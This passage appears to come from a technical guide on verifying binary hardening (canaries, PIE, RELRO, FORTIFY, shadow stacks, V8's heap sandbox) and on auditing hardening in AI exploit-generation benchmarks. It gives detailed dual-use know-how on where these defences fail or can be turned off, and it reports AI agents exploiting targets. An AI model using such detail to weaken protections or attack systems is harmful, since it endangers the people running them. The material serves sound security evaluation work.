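Developers use pairs of builds like this to test the checking tools. One script on GitHub, *test security check*, compiles a small program with an executable stack and with canaries, RELRO and PIE off. It then runs the project's checker and tests whether the failure message names all four settings and control-flow protection. Without such a test, developers might not notice a checker that wrongly passes everything, since a well-built program would pass either way.

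### From Klein's script to the Go version

Klein added kernel checks in version 1.3, and his *checksec.sh* page still lists version 1.5, from 2011, as the latest. Brian Davis, whom Klein thanks as a contributor in that version, maintains the current project, which has been on GitHub since February 2014. The script grew from 882 lines in version 1.5 to 2,111 by the time of the 2021 tutorial.

Davis's project has since moved from shell script to Go. According to a copy of its documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *Checksec* entry, it moved because each new check tended to need another outside program, and small embedded systems and minimal containers often lack those programs. The Go version is also about 15 times faster, scanning a directory of 694 files in 0.7 seconds instead of 10.3. The current release is 3.2.0, according to the openSUSE manual, and Arch Linux's *checksec 3.2.0-2* (2026) shows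 a package built in June.

Auditors could run the older shell script with `bash -x` to see every command behind a result, and the 2021 tutorial derives the rules from this output. They can't do this with the compiled program, although its source code is public. Another developer maintains a continuation of the shell version, *checksec.sh*, on GitHub.

The command syntax also changed, from `checksec --file=./host-on` to `checksec file ./host-on`. Both versions can print JSON, but the values differ. For a program with a canary, the tutorial's version printed `yes`, and version 3.0.1 prints `Canary Found`. A script that checks for `yes` would therefore treat every program as unprotected after the upgrade. The Go version also dropped CSV output and added YAML.

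Some developers want a build to stop when a setting is missing. The manual for version 3.2.0 lists no option for this. Most commands return an error code only when something goes badly wrong, such as an unreadable file, so a program with every defence off still counts as a successful run. A build script can make the decision itself from the JSON. With the layout of version 3.0.1, this command does so for two settings:

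```
checksec file ./host-on --output json |
    jq -e '.[0].checks
           | .relro == "Full RELRO" and .nx == "NX enabled"'
```

`jq` is a common tool for reading JSON, and its `-e` option returns an error code if the condition is false.

Hardening-check can pass or fail a binary without a second tool. It returns 0 if it finds every setting and 1 if any is missing, and the user can exempt individual settings. It looks for both Intel and Arm marks in every file, but a program built for one type of processor never has the other's marks, so on a PC the user has to exempt the Arm setting. `hardening-check ./host-on` would fail there, while `hardening-check --nobranchprotection ./host-on` should pass.

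### Tools that use other evidence

Hardening-check also reports uncertainty more often than checksec. If a program has no function symbols, hardening-check prints "unknown" for canaries, whereas Klein's check of a file prints "No canary found". Hardening-check also prints "unknown" for FORTIFY if the program uses no functions that FORTIFY could have checked. To look for protection against stack clashes, in which the stack grows past its limit into other memory, it disassembles the program and searches for a particular sequence of instructions, printing "unknown" if it doesn't find one.

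Fedora's annocheck goes further by reading a record of how the program was built. A compiler plugin called annobin records the compiler's settings in the ELF file, as Red Hat's *The Annobin project* explains, and annocheck compares them with a list of expected options. Annocheck also has tools for other kinds of analysis, but Red Hat's *annocheck examining the contents of binary files* (2019) calls this hardening checker arguably the most important.

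The notes can record settings that function names don't reveal. The Checksec project says there is no reliable way to tell from a program whether FORTIFY was at level 1, 2 or 3. A copy of Annocheck's source code on CentOS has a test for level 2 and another for an optimisation level of at least `-O2`. Annocheck would therefore catch the mistake with the missing `-O2` directly, and could point to the cause. It also examines the code itself, with one test checking that a program's first instruction is ENDBR, which marks a valid destination for an indirect jump.

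Annocheck's weakness is that someone has to enable the plugin when compiling the program. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux do this automatically in their package builds, according to the annobin manual on Sourceware, and developers on other systems can add the plugin to the compiler's command line. If an evaluator compiled a target without it, annocheck has much less information to check. Evaluators who build their own targets could add the plugin with fairly little effort, while outsiders who have only the finished program are better off using checksec or hardening-check.

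The qchecksec tool for QNX, an operating system for embedded devices, similarly detects FORTIFY by inspecting recorded compiler options. Its developers consider a search for `_chk` names unreliable because the build tools can switch back to an ordinary function when they determine that no overflow is possible, so a program built with FORTIFY may contain no checked functions.

Windows programs use the PE file format, so the ELF rules don't apply to them. Many of the settings are single bits in a header. The source code of *checksec 0.0.6* on Docs.rs lists them, including DYNAMIC_BASE for ASLR, NX_COMPAT for NX and GUARD_CF for Control Flow Guard, Microsoft's check on indirect calls. Winchecksec, a tool from Trail of Bits, reads these bits and other evidence, such as digital signatures and the Windows version of stack canaries.

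A header bit can be misleading on Windows too. Trail of Bits' *Effortless security feature detection with Winchecksec* (2018) explains why the tool reports "Dynamic Base" and ASLR separately. "Dynamic Base" means the developer has requested a random address. Windows can provide one only if the file still has its relocation table, which lists the places in the code to adjust when the program moves. If the developer has removed the table, Winchecksec reports the request as present but ASLR as missing. Similarly, Klein's script prints "full" for RELRO only if it finds both the header and BIND_NOW.

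Trail of Bits later built Checksec Anywhere on the Rust version to cover Linux, Windows and Apple programs in one tool. It runs in a web browser and analyses files on the user's own machine, so an evaluator can check an unreleased target without uploading it. It also disassembles programs to read some Windows settings. Users can share the results through a link that doesn't reveal the program, so an evaluator could publish a private target's settings.

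## What a reading of the file does not show

Two targets with the same checksec line can differ a lot in how hard they are to exploit. One reason is that checksec reports a single result for a file that may contain thousands of functions. Another is that some defences depend on the kernel, the processor and the C library to work at all when the program runs.

Checksec can report a defence that the relevant code does not have (a false positive) or miss one that is on (a false negative).

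### How many functions have a canary

Checksec prints "Canary found" whether a file has one protected function or ten thousand. The number of functions the compiler protects depends mainly on the protection level the builder chose.

| Level | GCC option | Functions that get a canary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | `-fstack-protector` | Those with a character array of 8 bytes or more, or a call to `alloca`, which reserves stack memory while the program runs |
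| Strong | `-fstack-protector-strong` | Also those with any other local array, and those that pass on the address of a local variable |
| All | `-fstack-protector-all` | Every function |

GCC's manual also describes an "explicit" level, which protects only the functions that a programmer has marked. Protected functions at every level call the same error handler, `__stack_chk_fail`, so checksec can't distinguish the levels.

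The share of all functions that have a canary would be a poor measure, because many functions have nothing to overflow. Poplawski (2015), in *RFC mass bug reporting*, a thread on a Fedora mailing list, quotes an example from another developer, Steve Grubb. It is a function that adds two numbers and returns the result. A canary there would cost time and protect nothing. A better measure leaves such functions out:

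```
coverage = protected functions / functions that qualify
```

A function qualifies here if the strong rules would protect it. In this example, a program has five functions, and the compiler keeps them separate.

| Function | Local variables | Basic | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `save_hostname` | Array of 64 characters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `save_country` | Array of 4 characters | No | Yes | Yes |
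| `save_scores` | Array of 16 integers | No | Yes | Yes |
| `read_port` | One integer, whose address goes to `sscanf` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `add` | None | No | No | Yes |

Four of the five functions qualify. The basic build protects one of them, so its coverage is 25%. The strong build covers 100%, and so does the "all" build, since its extra canary in `add` doesn't count. Checksec prints "Canary found" for all three.

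Even the basic level varies between systems. Kees Cook (2014) wrote in *-fstack-protector-strong* that various distributions had lowered the basic threshold from 8 characters to 4. With the lower threshold, the basic build would also protect `save_country` and reach 50%.

Cook's figures for the Linux kernel show a similar gap in a large program. Of the 36,110 functions in his build, basic protected 1,015 and strong protected 7,401. If the 7,401 are the functions that qualify, basic covered 14% of them. Han Shen (2012) originally proposed the strong level in *Add a new option "-fstack-protector-strong"*, partly because basic protected less than 2% of functions, which Google's security team did not consider secure enough.

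Cook also wrote a short program that copies data from the command line into a structure of two integers. Given too much data, the basic build crashed trying to return to an invalid address, which means the overflow had overwritten the return address undetected. The strong build detected the overflow and stopped.

In tests by Depuydt and colleagues, the "all" level did not detect significantly more overflows than "strong". It slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 2 to 3%, compared with less than 0.5% for "strong".

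For a test target, an evaluator mostly needs to know whether the function with the known bug has a canary. If the bug is in `read_port`, the basic build has no canary in that function, and "Canary found" is a false positive for the test. Wang and colleagues name `-fstack-protector` as ExploitGym's switch for canaries. If they mean the basic level, some bugs in targets with "canaries on" may be in functions without a canary.

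### Counting the protected functions

An auditor can count protected functions by disassembling the program. On a 64-bit PC, this command prints the number of functions that call the canary's error handler:

```
objdump -d target |
    awk '/^[0-9a-f]+ <.*>:$/       { name = $2 }
         /call.*<__stack_chk_fail/ { found[name] = 1 }
         END { for (f in found) n++; print n + 0 }'
```

The command needs the full symbol table to find where each function starts. If the auditor prints the names instead of the total, the list will also show whether the function with the bug is among them.

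The auditor can find out how many functions qualify by compiling the same source with `-fstack-protector-strong` and repeating the count. Both builds need the same compiler and optimisation level, because compilers often merge small functions into their callers, which changes the count. If a program supposedly used the strong level, coverage below 100% would suggest that somebody compiled part of it with other options.

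A tool from the security company Binarly reports what percentage of all the program's own functions have a canary, including functions that don't qualify for one in the total. By that measure, Cook's strong kernel would score 20.5% even though every qualifying function has a canary. A low percentage from such a tool is therefore not a sign of a badly built program.

Canaries can also be less effective than the count suggests. On 64-bit Arm processors, outdated versions of GCC may fail to protect arrays whose size is set at run time, according to OpenSSF. The file contains the error handler's name either way, so an auditor would need the compiler version to spot this.

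### Static linking and stripped symbols

A static program contains its own copy of the C library code it uses, instead of loading the library at startup. A 2017 patch message on Sourceware shows that the static GNU C library defines `__stack_chk_fail`. On some systems, the library's own functions also have canaries, whatever options the program's builder chose.

Suppose somebody on such a system compiles `host.c`, the 64-byte buffer program, with `-static -fno-stack-protector`. None of the functions in `host.c` gets a canary, but library code in the compiled file calls the error handler, so Klein's script should print "Canary found", a false positive for `save_hostname`.

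Stripping the static program has the opposite effect. The program imports no functions whose names would survive, so Klein's script would print "No canary found" even for a static program built with the "all" level. The Rust version searches only the dynamic symbol table, which ordinary static programs don't have, so it should give this false negative even before stripping.

Stripping can also hide Clang's CFI from checksec, even in a dynamically linked program, although the checks remain in the code. Binarly searches for the instructions that perform the checks, which still works on a stripped file.

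QNX's checker prints "Canary unknown" when it can't inspect the compiler options, so it avoids some of these false negatives. But it prints "No PIE" both for any static program and for a program built without the PIE option, so that result is ambiguous.

Relying on function names causes mistakes too. In *ICC stack protection false negative* (2014), a user reports that hardening-check misses canaries from Intel's compiler, and Cook replies by asking for documentation. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, could produce a false positive. Its debug builds define their own `__stack_chk_fail` to print an extra message, so the name can be in the file even if no function is protected.

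### Libraries with their own settings

Most hardening options protect only the code compiled with them, so OpenSSF warns about projects that include precompiled libraries. If the builder links such a library into the program's file, checksec reports one result for the library and the program's own code together.

Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, has a script that checks whether its finished programs have stack canaries, which detect some buffer overflows. In *`security-check.py` produces false positive result for stack smashing protection*, a user reported that the script accepted a program built with `-fno-stack-protector`, the option that turns canaries off. The program still imported `__stack_chk_fail`, the function called when a canary has been overwritten, and a maintainer closed the report in January 2024 because they saw no false positive. Both views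 make sense. The file did refer to that function, probably because of library code built with its own settings, but the reference did not show whether Bitcoin Core's own functions had canaries.

Fedora's *RFC mass bug reporting* thread contains the opposite case. Checksec printed "No canary found" for seven files from GlusterFS, a networked file system, although its developers had compiled all the sources at the strong level. One developer thought it entirely plausible that no function in those files needed a canary. If so, the result wrongly suggests that the compiler option was off, but the program isn't missing any canaries it needs.

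Libraries in separate files need separate checks. In experiments by Depuydt and colleagues, canaries in the C library's own functions caught overflows in eight GCC and six Clang test programs that had canaries turned off. They ran their tests on Gentoo, a Linux distribution that compiles its packages from source, so that they could also choose the libraries' settings. Evaluators who want full control over a target could do the same.

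### FORTIFY with nothing to check

If a programmer replaced `strcpy` in `save_hostname` with a hand-written loop and compiled with FORTIFY on, Klein's script would print "No", with both counts at zero. That would be a false negative for the compiler option, but it would correctly suggest that FORTIFY no longer catches the overflow. Hardening-check would report "unknown", which is more accurate.

A false positive is a bigger problem for somebody interpreting a test. Checksec can print "Yes" when the call with the bug has no check. OpenSSF describes a common cause. C programmers have long put an array at the end of a structure and then used memory past its stated length. GCC and Clang therefore treat the size of any array at the end of a structure as unknown, so by default FORTIFY can't check copies into it. The option `-fstrict-flex-arrays=3` makes the compiler rely on the stated length.

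A program could call `__strcpy_chk` in one place and plain `strcpy` in another. Klein's script would count both and print 1 for Fortified and 2 for Fortifiable. Only the disassembly or the source would show which version the buggy function calls.

A build log can show which options the compiler received, as long as it covers the bundled libraries too. But auditors have to read the whole command line, because a later option usually overrides an earlier one. Compiler defaults, such as Ubuntu's for FORTIFY, don't appear in the log, so FORTIFY may have been on even if the log doesn't mention it. OpenSSF suggests running the compiler with `-v`, which prints the full command, including defaults.

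### Address randomisation and executable memory

Linux shows most run-time settings as text in the `/proc` directory, but an auditor has to read them on the machine that runs the test. Containers share their host's kernel, so two laboratories can run the same container image and get different defences if one host has ASLR on and the other has it off. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the auditor has to read its settings from inside the virtual machine.

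The system-wide ASLR setting is in `/proc/sys/kernel/randomize_va_space`. Researchers sometimes change it for ordinary reasons; Depuydt and colleagues turned ASLR off to get the same results on every run. With ASLR off, a target that checksec reports as "PIE enabled" loads at a predictable address.

ASLR can also be off for one program while the system-wide setting is on. Debuggers often start programs this way to make addresses repeatable. The flag is in `/proc/PID/personality`, where `PID` is the process ID. A value that includes `00040000` means ASLR is off. A more direct test is to start the target twice and compare the addresses in `/proc/PID/maps`.

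Some servers make a copy of themselves for each connection. All the copies have the same memory addresses and normally the same canary, so an attacker can learn from failed guesses as long as the original process keeps running. This makes address randomisation and the canary weaker defences than they are in a program that restarts from scratch. Evaluators should record how the target restarts after a crash as well as whether the two defences are on.

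The `maps` file also shows whether NX is working. The line for the stack normally has the permissions `rw-p`, and an `x` there means the stack is executable. OpenSSF notes that, on 64-bit PCs, Linux before version 5.8 made other readable memory executable as well as the stack if the program's file had no GNU_STACK header.

"NX enabled" in checksec refers only to the stack. V8 compiles JavaScript to machine code as a script runs, so it has to create its own executable memory, which the auditor can also find in the `maps` file.

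### A shadow stack that the program only supports

The SHSTK mark in a file shows that the program can work with a shadow stack, and the Linux kernel does not act on it directly. The loader has to ask the kernel to turn the shadow stack on when the program starts. An auditor can check each requirement in turn:

```
readelf -n ./target | grep SHSTK
    -> the program supports a shadow stack

grep user_shstk /proc/cpuinfo
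    -> the processor and kernel support one

grep x86_Thread_features: /proc/PID/status
    -> "shstk" here means that the process is using one
```

Only the third check shows that the return addresses are protected. The first two can succeed while the third fails, because the GNU C library also needs its own run-time setting. An administrator can turn the feature off for the whole machine with the boot parameter `nousershstk`, which then appears in `/proc/cmdline`.

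The auditor has to read the target's status, not that of the script that launches it, because the kernel turns the shadow stack off whenever a process starts a new program, and that program's loader has to turn it on again. The kernel also keeps the setting separately for each thread, but new threads inherit it, so a program that starts with a shadow stack should normally have one throughout.

Another way to check a defence is to trigger it. Many benchmarks come with an input that crashes the target, and the kind of crash can show what stopped the program. Depuydt and colleagues sorted their results this way. A failed canary check prints "stack smashing detected", while a shadow stack violation causes a memory fault with the code `SEGV_CPERR`, which the tracing program `strace` displays. In Cook's example, FORTIFY printed "buffer overflow detected". An ordinary crash is weaker evidence that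 a defence is off, because the program may fail before it reaches the check. Depuydt and colleagues found cases in which the program crashed because it read an overwritten stack's canary as an address.

### Kernel settings, filters and the C library

For Linux kernel targets, Binarly's tool extracts the build configuration from the kernel file, if the builder chose to store it there. But kernel address randomisation also depends on how the machine starts. A kernel built with randomisation will still load at a fixed address if `/proc/cmdline` contains `nokaslr`, the parameter that Wang and colleagues used for ExploitGym. In that case, checking only the kernel file would wrongly indicate that randomisation is enabled.

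Limits on user namespaces are also run-time settings. ExploitGym changes `/proc/sys/kernel/unprivileged_userns_clone`, where a value of 0 stops unprivileged processes from creating user namespaces. Kernels without this file may still limit them, so the auditor should then check `/proc/sys/user/max_user_namespaces`, where 0 blocks new namespaces, and the rules of any other security system on the machine, such as AppArmor.

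A system-call filter restricts the requests that a process can make to the kernel. The line `Seccomp: 2` in `/proc/PID/status` means that a filter is active, but it doesn't show which requests the filter blocks. A filter that blocks almost nothing produces the same line as a strict one. The auditor also needs the filter's policy, which is usually in the settings of the container or sandbox.

A process sandbox combines such filters with other limits. ExploitGym's kernel targets use one called nsjail, which also restricts namespaces and administrator-like powers. `/proc/PID/status` lists a process's powers, and `/proc/PID/ns` shows its namespaces. Both describe one process at the moment they are read, while the sandbox's launch settings show the limits the evaluator meant to apply. Checking both the process and the settings makes sense because a mistake in the launch script could leave a process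 outside its sandbox.

The C library version can make an exploit harder or easier even if the program's file stays the same. For example, the library manages the heap, and newer versions of the GNU C library check the heap's internal records more strictly. The auditor can find the version by running `ldd --version` in the target's container, and `/proc/PID/maps` shows which copy of the library the process loaded. A static program contains its own copy, so the system's version doesn't affect it.

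### V8's heap sandbox

V8's most important defence, its sandbox, does not appear in any standard checksec column. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) explains why V8 needed a defence different from the usual ones. Every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and 60% of those bugs were in V8. Most V8 bugs are subtle logic errors that lead the engine to corrupt its own heap, where it keeps JavaScript objects.

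V8's heap sandbox is meant to keep memory corruption inside a reserved region of address space. Without it, an object that represents a block of data contains the block's full address, and an attacker who can change that address can make V8 read or write elsewhere in the process. With the sandbox, V8 reserves one terabyte for the region and stores the block's distance from its start as a 40-bit number. Forty bits cover one terabyte, so even a corrupted value points inside the sandbox. For data outside the sandbox, the object holds a position in a table of addresses, which V8 also keeps outside. An attacker who controls the heap still needs a second bug to escape the sandbox.

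None of checksec's columns shows whether V8's heap sandbox is on. When Wang and colleagues turned on the sandbox and ASLR for ExploitGym's V8 targets, the best model lost more than half of its successes, but checksec should print the same line before and after the change.

Lee and Brumley argue that a test without the sandbox measures a different capability. On their 16-step scale for ExploitBench, four steps involve control over objects and memory inside the sandbox, and reading or writing memory anywhere in the process comes later. Without the sandbox, an agent could go from those four steps to reading or writing memory anywhere in the process, with no need to find a way out.

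The builder turns the sandbox on or off with `v8_enable_sandbox`, and nobody can change it when the program runs. The build settings are therefore the best evidence. The sandbox is on by default on supported 64-bit systems, according to V8's *Sandbox Readme*, so a settings file that does not mention it may still belong to a build that has it. In a build directory called `out/release`, this command prints the value that applies:

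```
gn args out/release --list=v8_enable_sandbox
```

Someone who has only the compiled program can try starting it with `--sandbox-testing`, which V8 accepts on any build with the sandbox. The sandbox's one-terabyte region should also appear in `/proc/PID/maps`, but this is weaker evidence because some sanitizers reserve very large regions too.

The testing option should be off during the evaluation. If the builder has also set `v8_enable_memory_corruption_api`, the option gives scripts a ready-made way to change any memory inside the sandbox. An agent could then do this without the V8 bug it would normally need, even though the sandbox is on.

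The V8 version also matters, because the sandbox has developed over time and two targets described as "sandbox on" could have quite different protection. Chrome turned the sandbox on by default about two years before Chrome 123, but V8's developers still described the Chrome 123 version as a sort of "beta" and said they had problems to fix before it became a strong barrier.

Chrome also has a process sandbox, which Chromium's *Sandbox Library* builds from the operating system's features. It limits what a whole process can do, whereas the heap sandbox limits which memory V8's objects can refer to. "Sandbox off" in a report could mean either one. ExploitGym and ExploitBench run V8 in a small program without the rest of the browser, so running code there does not show that an agent could escape Chrome's process sandbox.

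### Where to find each setting

For kernel targets in a virtual machine, "host" in this table means the system inside the virtual machine. A dash means the place gives little or no useful evidence.

| Setting | File | Build log | Running process | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NX for the stack | GNU_STACK header | Linker options | Stack permissions in `maps` | Kernel version, if the header is missing |
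| PIE | File type and DEBUG entry | PIE options | – | – |
| ASLR | – | – | `personality`, and addresses in `maps` over two runs | `randomize_va_space` |
| RELRO | GNU_RELRO and BIND_NOW | Linker options | – | – |
| Canary in at least one function | `__stack_chk_fail`, with care for static files | Compiler level | Message after an overflow | – |
| Canary coverage | Disassembly with symbols | Level for the program and each library | – | – |
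| FORTIFY | Names of checked functions, and disassembly of the buggy function | FORTIFY level and optimisation | Message after an overflow | – |
| Clang CFI | Names, if not stripped, or disassembly | CFI options | – | – |
| Shadow stack | SHSTK mark, for support only | Compiler option, for support only | `x86_Thread_features` in `status` | `user_shstk` in `cpuinfo`, and boot parameters |
| Kernel address randomisation | Stored kernel configuration, for support only | Kernel configuration, for support only | – | `nokaslr` in `/proc/cmdline` |
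| User-namespace limits | – | – | – | Namespace settings in `/proc/sys`, and security rules |
| System-call filter | – | – | `Seccomp` in `status`, with the policy | – |
| Process sandbox | – | – | Powers and namespaces, with the launch settings | – |
| C library version | Static programs only | Static programs only | Library path in `maps` | – |
| V8 heap sandbox | No standard checksec column | `v8_enable_sandbox` and V8 version | Trial with `--sandbox-testing` | – |

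## Surveying a whole set of test targets

A benchmark can contain hundreds of targets with different hardening settings. Someone has to check every target and count the results before reporting that "the targets had canaries". Scanning with checksec is quick, but finding the right files and deciding what to count take longer, and both can change the result.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no checksec survey of an AI exploitation benchmark by early December 2026, though one could exist elsewhere. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its benchmark has 100 tasks based on real bugs in 53 open-source projects. An agent gets compiled versions of a program from before and after a security fix, without source code, and tries to exploit the older one. The researchers measured the size of every target (the medians are 1.60 MiB and 2,794 functions), but their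 table of measurements doesn't include hardening settings.

Other papers list each target without these settings. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) gives a description and a list of tools for each capture-the-flag challenge, but mentions canaries only in notes on how to solve a few of them. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) gives each target's type of flaw, programming language and number of lines.

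*Cyber-Zero* (2025), a paper on training agents without running real programs, prints checksec output for one challenge, showing a canary, partial RELRO, no PIE and NX off. A survey can't use this output because a language model simulating the terminal wrote it, without reading an actual file.

### From the task list to the results

An auditor first lists every task and drops those with no native program to attack, such as tasks that target websites or smart contracts. The benchmark's own labels may not be enough to decide which tasks to drop. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures* labels some small C programs "binary", including one with a hardcoded password and one with predictable login tokens. An attacker can exploit either flaw without corrupting memory, so canaries and PIE make no difference. The auditor should drop these two as well, but keep the "binary" target with a use-after-free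 bug, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

Wang and colleagues made a similar exclusion when they built ExploitGym, leaving out script interpreters that let any script run system commands, because an agent could succeed on them with one line of script.

Next, the auditor has to find the program under attack, which is usually one of many in the container. In CyberBinGym, the standard tool `socat` listens for network connections and passes them to the target, and a small helper program gives access to the flag. An auditor who scanned the program listening on the network would get the settings of `socat` instead of the target's.

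Sometimes the bug is in a library. In CyberBinGym's task 25292, the main program is a thin wrapper called `fuzz_keyring`, and the faulty code is in the shared library `librnp-0.so.0`. Even a canary in every wrapper function would not protect the buggy library function. In a case like this, the auditor should take the canary and FORTIFY readings from the library and the PIE reading from the main program.

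When a benchmark also supplies the fixed version, comparing it with the vulnerable one is an easy way to catch some of these cases. The two copies of `fuzz_keyring` are identical byte for byte, so the fix must have changed another file. If the copies differ, the bug may still be elsewhere, because rebuilding a program can change its file.

The auditor also needs the right build. CyberBinGym has a vulnerable and a fixed build for each task, and separate builds with sanitizers for checking crashes. Only the vulnerable build in the container under attack belongs in the survey. These commands copy a target out of a Docker container image without starting it, record its hash and scan it:

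```
mkdir -p targets results
docker create --name task17 IMAGE
docker cp -L task17:/path/to/target targets/task17
sha256sum targets/task17 >> hashes.txt
checksec file targets/task17 --output json > results/task17.json
```

The auditor then starts the target as the evaluator would and reads the run-time settings, such as ASLR and the shadow stack. An outsider can do this only on their own machine, where the settings may differ from those on the evaluator's machine, so the evaluator has to report the settings on theirs.

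The results should include each file's hash, the container image's digest (a hash of the whole image) and the version of checksec. The file hash lets others confirm that they have the same target, which matters because a benchmark's maintainers could rebuild a target with different options and keep the task's name.

Auditors will be unable to scan some targets. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark with Windows targets, but licences prevent its developers from redistributing the images and programs, so only someone who has those files can publish their settings. Auditors should record these targets as "unknown", not "off", along with any file that has too few symbols for a reliable reading. Kernel and V8 targets need their own tables because the standard checksec columns omit their most important defences.

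### Three million programs from firmware

Researchers have done much larger surveys of this kind on firmware, the software inside devices such as routers and cameras. For *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) downloaded 18,020 firmware images from 38 vendors and managed to unpack 10,685 of them, which contained about 3 million programs and libraries. For comparison, they also scanned 34,000 files from Debian, a Linux distribution for ordinary computers.

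Their rules were mostly the same as checksec's. For static programs without symbols, they searched for the error message "stack smashing detected" and then disassembled the file to see whether other functions called the code that prints it. This method found canaries in hundreds of programs where existing tools had missed them. Like checksec's rule, it shows only that at least one function in the file has a canary.

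| Setting | All firmware files | Average of the vendors' rates | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | 29.7% | 10.7% | 85.3% |
| RELRO, partial or full | 18.3% | 5.2% | 98.1% |
| NX | 76.2% | 41.5% | 99.7% |
| FORTIFY | 22.5% | 3.5% | 55.6% |
| PIE | 11.6% | 16.5% | 94.0% |

The first two columns use the same data, but the first weights every file equally and the second weights every vendor equally. They differ a lot because two makers of network storage devices, Synology and QNAP, supplied more than half of the files and used canaries far more than most vendors. Their products contain about 95% of the files with canaries. Without these two vendors, the canary rate falls from 29.7% to 3.28%.

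Many of the files are also copies, because vendors reuse programs across products and versions. Yu and colleagues found that only 8.9% of the files were distinct. If each distinct file counted once per vendor, Synology's share of the sample would fall from 46% to about a quarter.

Both columns are correct. The first gives the chance that a file picked at random from the collection has a setting, and the second describes the average vendor. But a reader who saw only "29.7% have canaries" would probably get the wrong idea of a typical router.

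A missing setting was not always the vendor's choice. Most of the programs without NX were for MIPS processors. Linux on MIPS needed an executable stack until a kernel change in 2016, because it ran small pieces of code there to emulate certain floating-point instructions. A survey that covers several kinds of processor should report "off" separately from "not available".

These figures are several years old and cover only devices that run Linux. For microcontrollers, the much smaller chips in simple devices, *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) cites a canary rate below 0.2%.

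Yu and colleagues read files without running the devices, so they could not tell which programs a device used or whether a boot option had turned off a kernel defence. An auditor surveying a benchmark is better placed, because the task identifies the program under attack and the auditor can run it.

### Virtual-reality headsets and the rule for CFI

In *Virtual Reality, Real Problems*, Simhadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of survey across successive firmware releases. They collected more than 300 firmware versions, released between 2019 and 2024, for six headsets from Meta and Pico. The headsets run modified versions of Android, and each firmware version contains thousands of programs and libraries.

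| Setting | Rule | Files without it, Quest 3 | Files without it, Pico 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | `__stack_chk_fail` among the symbols or in the table of library addresses | 436 | 219 |
| CFI | A name with `.cfi` in the symbol table | 2,909 | 4,207 |
| FORTIFY | A function name ending in `_chk`, or the message "buffer overflow detected" | 1,950 | 2,071 |
| NX | A GNU_STACK header that is not executable | 10 | 5 |
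| RELRO | A GNU_RELRO header | 10 | 13 |

The counts are for each headset's latest firmware. Firmware versions averaged 3,351 such files on the Quest 3 and 4,350 on the Pico 4, so by these rules nearly all files had NX and very few had CFI.

If a file's symbol table has a name containing `.cfi`, the compiler very probably added CFI to at least part of the file. A file without such a name may still have CFI, because stripping can remove the name and leave the checks in place. The Rust version of checksec also searches the dynamic symbol table, so a stripped file with CFI could still pass its test.

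The figures of 2,909 and 4,207 are therefore best treated as upper limits, since the true numbers could be much lower if many of the files were stripped. Simhadri and colleagues conclude that CFI is consistently absent from thousands of files, but the rule cannot establish this. A better survey would mark a stripped file with no match as "unknown" and disassemble a sample of these files to look for the checks. The auditor could also test the rule on a program known to have CFI, before and after stripping it.

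The researchers set out to study full RELRO, but their rule looks for a GNU_RELRO header, which is also present with partial RELRO. Their count of files without RELRO is fine, but it doesn't show how many of the other files had full RELRO.

Their results over time also show why a survey needs the total number of files as well as the number that lack a protection. On the newer Quest headsets, the number of files without canaries jumped to about 1,000 in early 2024 and then dropped sharply. Meta had added a large group of files whose names start with `libxplat`, most of them without hardening, and later removed many of them. The jump did not mean Meta had turned canaries off in existing programs.

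Pico told the researchers that it requires hardening only for high-risk programs, such as those that offer services to the outside. If it follows this policy, an average over all files is a poor measure of how well the programs an attacker could reach are hardened. An auditor who scanned every file in a benchmark's containers and averaged the results would have the same problem.

### What to count

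The task is usually the most useful unit to count in a benchmark, because evaluators score models by task. If 60% of tasks have a canary in the target, a reader can compare that figure with the success rate. Counting distinct files describes the software better when several tasks share one program. Counting by project gives each development team equal weight, so a project with many bugs can't dominate the result.

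The number of tasks can differ considerably from the number of bugs or projects. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* has 45 tasks based on 40 known bugs. ExploitGym has 520 bugs in ordinary programs, an average of about three per project. Tasks from the same project often share a build script and therefore their settings, so these 520 tasks provide less independent information than 520 tasks with independently chosen settings would.

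A survey can be meaningless if it counts several builds of the same bug together. ExploitGym has separate switches for canaries and PIE, so each ordinary program can be built four ways, giving 2,080 files in total. Exactly half of those files would be built with canaries on, whichever builds the evaluators used for their main results. The survey should give each configuration its own row, next to the scores that models achieved on it.

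To learn which defences models actually overcame, an auditor could also weight each task by how often models solve it. But one run is a poor guide to how often a model can solve a task. Wijayadi and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 three times on 20 tasks. It exploited 11.7% of tasks in an average run and 25% in at least one of the three. Their figure for two runs was 20%. Together, these figures imply that the agent solved two tasks twice, three tasks once and none all three times.

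After a success, another run on the same task therefore succeeded less than a third of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the 20 targets that Codex had exploited in the main test, this time with canaries, PIE, full RELRO, NX and FORTIFY. Codex exploited only two of them. Judging by the repeated runs, it might have exploited only about six in a second attempt on the original builds. The hardening probably still made a difference, but a smaller one than the fall from 20 to two suggests. Wijayadi and colleagues also caution that variation between runs accounts for part of the fall.

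Weights based on solves should therefore come from several runs per task. The unweighted count is still necessary because it is the only one that doesn't change when a new model comes out.

### A worked example with 40 tasks

A hypothetical benchmark has 40 tasks. Nine involve web flaws, four involve smart contracts, and two involve C programs with a hardcoded password. The other 25 involve native targets with memory bugs. Each of these has one build, and checksec can read every file.

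| Setting | Tasks with it, out of 25 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NX | 24 | 96% | 80% to 99% |
| Stack canary | 15 | 60% | 41% to 77% |
| PIE | 12 | 48% | 30% to 67% |
| Full RELRO | 10 | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| FORTIFY | 8 | 32% | 17% to 52% |

If the auditor had forgotten to drop the other 15 tasks, the canary rate would be 15 out of 40, or 38%. That calculation would count a website as a program with its canaries off.

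The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest textbook method for small samples. With `k` tasks out of `n`, `p = k/n` and `z = 1.96`:

```
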